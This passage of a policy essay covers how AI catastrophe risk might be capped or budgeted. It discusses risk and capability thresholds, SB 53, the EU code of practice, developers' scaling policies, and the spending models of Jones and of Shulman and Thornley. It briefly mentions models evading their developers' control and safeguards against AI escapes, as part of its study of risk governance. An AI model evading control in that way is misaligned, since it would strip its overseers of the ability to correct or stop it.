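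Companies have legal and commercial reasons to keep such records private. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested legal protection for developers that report risks in good faith. They also pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs as a neutral third party because companies were reluctant to share data directly with their regulator. A similar body for AI could collect reports of the harmless breaches that state laws leave out.

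## Setting a limit or a budget for AI catastrophe

A government could use an estimate of the risk from AI to set a limit on that risk, as the NRC did with its safety goals, or to decide how much to spend on reducing it. By late 2026 lawmakers and AI companies had adopted limits, but mostly without probabilities. No government appears to have based an AI safety budget on expected losses, although economists have calculated how large such a budget might be.

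### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

The simplest limit for an AI model is a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose "systemic risk" and imposes extra duties on their developers. Computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

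A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards. One example is being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A risk threshold instead states how likely and how severe a harm may be. Under US aviation rules, for example, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. In an invented example, a regulator lets an AI model add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. One group a year attempts such an attack, and without AI it succeeds 1 time in 1,000. The model can then raise the chance of success to at most 1.1 in 1,000. If the attack has five equally hard steps and AI helps equally with each, the chance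 of completing each step can rise only from 25.1 to 25.6 percent.

An uplift study would need more than 100,000 people with the model and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting that difference. If the limit were ten times looser, the study would still need more than 2,000 people in each group. A strict risk threshold can therefore imply a capability threshold that nobody can test for.

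### The case for and against risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues argue for risk thresholds mainly because such thresholds concern the harm itself. A capability threshold can stop a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology may also unknowingly accept far more risk from one than from the other. Risk thresholds use the same units for both, though Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could get this benefit just by comparing risk estimates.

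Setting a threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterward that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But it gives the company a reason to produce a low risk estimate. Regulators could require outside assessors, or have a different assessor estimate each step of an attack.

The strongest objection to a risk threshold is that the risk estimates are unreliable. Developers know what their models can do, but governments hold the intelligence about possible attackers, so neither has all the information an estimate needs. Another objection is that general-purpose AI resembles electricity, whose suppliers can't foresee every use and shouldn't have to answer for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can restrict a threshold to particular harms, much as courts limit which consequences a defendant is liable for.

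They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not yet determine them, which seems right given how unreliable the risk estimates are. But capability thresholds are no more objective, since a company that picks one is also guessing how much risk that threshold allows.

### Choosing a level

Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries. Many allow a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million for any individual. They agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability is 1 in a million under British rules on transporting dangerous substances and 1 in 100 billion under Swiss rules for tunnels and fixed installations.

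Koessler and colleagues think AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis because its possible benefits are so unusual. The analyst has to decide how much harm the benefits can justify, how much weight to give the cost of precautions, and whether it is worse to stop a safe model or release a dangerous one. Maritime regulators answered the first question by borrowing aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because it leaves out much of the value of scientific discoveries.

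A limit also means little until the regulator says what it covers. American rocket-launch rules once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced them with a limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which allowed about the same total risk.

The hardest part of setting a limit for AI is choosing the baseline. If each of ten developers is allowed to add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, together they can add 1 in 1,000. If each developer measures its model against what competitors' models already make possible, every release can look harmless while the total risk keeps rising.

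### Limits in force by late 2026

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. An earlier draft set the threshold at 100 people, according to a July 2025 committee analysis from the California State Assembly.

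The definition specifies a severity but no probability. It also treats an incident that kills 51 people and one that kills everyone as the same kind of risk. Large developers have to publish their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and follow them, so in effect the state enforces whatever limit each company has chosen. They can change the thresholds if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

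The EU's AI Act says that measures to manage systemic risk should take account of both severity and probability. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which gives the details, commit to specifying "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and using them when deciding whether to develop or release a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says the criteria must be measurable, based on capabilities and set in advance, but each company decides how much risk is acceptable.

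Developers' own policies are similar. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, matched levels of capability with required safeguards, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company to keeping risks "below acceptable levels" but gave no probability. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, provides for published risk reports and outside reviews of them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also defined capability thresholds. In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues still described the industry's thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities, and gave "meaningful uplift" toward a biological weapon as an example of wording too vague to enforce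 consistently.

| Limit | Severity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents a safe landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| British nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | None |
| EU code of practice | Left to each developer | Left to each developer |
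| Developers' capability thresholds | Usually described in words | Usually none |

### Jones's estimate of what to spend

Setting a budget requires a money value for the harm. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, that amount spread over those years is roughly 5 to 10 percent of income each year.

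Jones compares the risk from AI with COVID-19. In response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly because people cut back on economic activity. Many experts put the risk from AI at least as high as that mortality rate. He admits the comparison is loose, since the pandemic was short and nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount.

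The $100,000 is what people should pay to remove the whole risk, and spending might remove only part of it. Jones's model therefore includes the effect of spending. With the notation simplified, his formula is:

remaining risk = R × (1 − m + m × (1 − k)^Y)

R is the risk of extinction without any spending, m is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and k is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove. Y is the total spent, in years of GDP.

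| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending (R) | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share that money can remove (m) | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Fraction of that share removed by a year's GDP (k) | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |

The model then finds the yearly spending that leaves a representative person best off, counting both the lost consumption and the better chance of survival. With the baseline inputs, this is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Changing one input at a time gives the following:

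| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| Modest value placed on future generations | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges above. The average recommended spending was 8.1 percent of GDP. The recommendation was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in a third.

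In Jones's model, the best budget is zero when even the first dollar would reduce the risk too little to be worth spending. With the other inputs at their baseline values, this happens if the risk is only 0.1 percent, or if money is one-fifth as effective. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI, spread evenly over time, is about 0.05 percent per decade, so the best budget using their estimate would be zero.

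### An apparent error in the cost

Jones's baseline result is hard to reconcile with the calculation he starts from. In his August 2025 slides, he notes that spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. That would cost about $85,000 per person, but if a life is valued at $10 million, a quarter-point reduction in the risk of death is worth only $25,000. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person for a reduction worth $33,000.

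The model still yields this recommendation, apparently because it counts only one year's cost for ten years of spending. With the full cost included, even the first dollar isn't worth spending in the baseline case. Spending becomes worthwhile at an extinction risk of about 2.4 percent over the decade, and at 5 percent the best budget is about 8 percent of GDP. The case for very large budgets therefore seems to require a higher risk than the 1 percent Jones emphasizes.

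A smaller budget may be easier to defend. In Jones's formula, the first dollars are only slightly more effective than later ones, but in the asteroid search a single cheap telescope provided most of the benefit. Some AI safety measures may be similarly cheap and effective. Jones says in the slides that $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of GDP, is straightforward to justify. To be worth the money, ten years of that spending would have to lower each American's risk of death by about 0.03 percentage points.

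### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion about several dangers at once. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on prevention than governments do now. They oppose basing government policy on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices that voters would reject.

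They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate that the chance of such a catastrophe is about 1.85 percent per decade, which gives each American about a 1 percent chance of dying in one. They list measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and assume they would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, preventing about 180,000 expected American deaths. They value each death prevented at $7 million and discount the total for ten years at 7 percent, which gives a benefit of $646 billion.

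These values are cautious. With a VSL of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3 percent and their best guess of a 0.5-point reduction, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The estimated 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk is the weakest part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many versions of the world that fit the current evidence, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. If the true reduction were below about 0.06 percentage points, the measures would fail the test under the cautious values.

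They have a better argument for the pandemic measures. They say these would be worth buying even if they only prevented pandemics like COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of a repeat by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the ten-year total, and there is no past AI disaster on which to base a similar estimate.

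### Actual spending

By any of these standards, current spending is tiny. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give an exact number, but that the right one was "way bigger than anything we're spending now." By his reckoning, even 1 percent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley mention a $20 million US government grant program for AI safety research in 2023. Estimates of total spending are rough because companies don't clearly separate safety research from other work. The title of one forum post, *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, implies a shortfall of more than a thousandfold.

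In *Existential AI risk*, a response to Jones, the Yale economist Judith Chevalier (2025) notes that Congress and the president kept up asteroid spending in their 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk. The United States does spend heavily on some uncertain dangers, such as climate change, for which Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, cites an estimate of 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP.

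### Whether the value of a life applies to extinction

The VSL is estimated from people's choices about small risks. People can't pay proportionally more to avoid much larger risks, because they would run out of money. Jones's model accounts for this by making each additional dollar of lost consumption reduce well-being more than the last.

Chevalier is concerned instead that society may not value preventing extinction at the sum of the individual lives. She tests this with asteroids. By her rough estimate, the United States spent about $3 billion to take 1.2 in 100,000 off the chance that an asteroid would wipe out its population over ten years. That implies about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses for a ten-year horizon.

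Chevalier's estimate treats a city-destroying asteroid that hits the United States as if it would kill the entire population. Leaving those impacts out raises the value to about $1.2 million, which is still low. She suggests that people may be bad at judging very small probabilities, and doesn't conclude that lives matter less in an extinction. Her explanation seems more plausible. If it is right, low spending on asteroids is evidence of neglect and a poor guide to what governments should spend.

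Countries also have an incentive to leave prevention to others. Someone who stayed home during the pandemic got much of the protection personally, but a country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone, including countries that contributed nothing. Shulman and Thornley partly address this problem by counting only benefits to Americans, and they still find prevention worthwhile. Their calculation can't resolve Chevalier's further worry that other countries might respond to American restraint by developing AI faster.

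### Whether spending would work, and what delay would cost

Nobody knows how much spending would reduce AI risk. Jones has no data to support his assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, so he tries almost every value from zero to 99 percent. His average of 8.1 percent of GDP depends on treating all those values as equally likely.

It is also unclear what governments would spend such sums on. There are too few safety researchers to use hundreds of billions of dollars soon, so much of the cost would probably come from building AI more slowly. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect AI development itself.

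Slowing AI development means giving up some of its benefits, a tradeoff Jones examined in a 2024 paper. He supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year but carried a one-time risk of killing everyone, and asked how large a risk people should accept. The answer is 33 percent if extra income loses its value fairly slowly as people get richer, but 2 percent or less if it loses its value faster. If AI also cut death rates in half, even cautious people would accept a risk of about 25 percent, because they care about their total chance of dying, whether from cancer or from AI.

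*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an online extension of that model, adds the option of pausing to work on safety and allows for some economic growth without advanced AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting high risks, because people no longer have to choose between accepting the risk now and never getting the benefits.

About 0.9 percent of Americans die each year. If AI could immediately halve that rate, a one-year pause would result in the deaths of an additional 0.45 percent of the population. As a rough estimate, the pause would therefore have to lower the risk of extinction by at least 0.45 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. That is more than the whole reduction in Jones's baseline case. The requirement would be lower if the analyst counted years of life instead of lives, since most people who die in a given year are old, or if the medical benefits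 took decades to arrive, as seems likely.

### A break-even sum for AI safety research

The $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI safety and governance can illustrate break-even analysis. A global catastrophe by their definition would kill about 183 million Americans. If each life is valued at $7 million and the total is discounted for ten years at 7 percent, the loss is about $650 trillion. The spending breaks even if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe over the decade by 1 in 65,000.

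Whether that is plausible depends on how large the risk is to begin with. The table treats each estimate as the chance of a catastrophe on this scale and spreads it evenly over time:

| Source of the estimate | Risk over ten years | Share the program must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | 1.05% | 0.15% |
| AI specialists in the 2022 tournament | 0.38% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 0.05% | 3% |

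Nobody could measure a change of 0.15 percent in the risk, or be sure of its direction, although these shares look easy to achieve even with the superforecasters' estimate. If the research made AI models more useful and companies deployed them sooner as a result, the program could raise the risk by as much as it was supposed to lower it.

The test is more demanding for a smaller disaster. If the loss were $1 trillion, discounted in the same way, the program would have to lower the chance of the disaster over the decade by about 2 percentage points. If that chance were 10 percent, the program would have to cut it by about a fifth. Researchers could at least look for evidence of an effect that large, for example by testing whether the safeguards the program produced stop a substantial share of attacks or escapes under realistic conditions.
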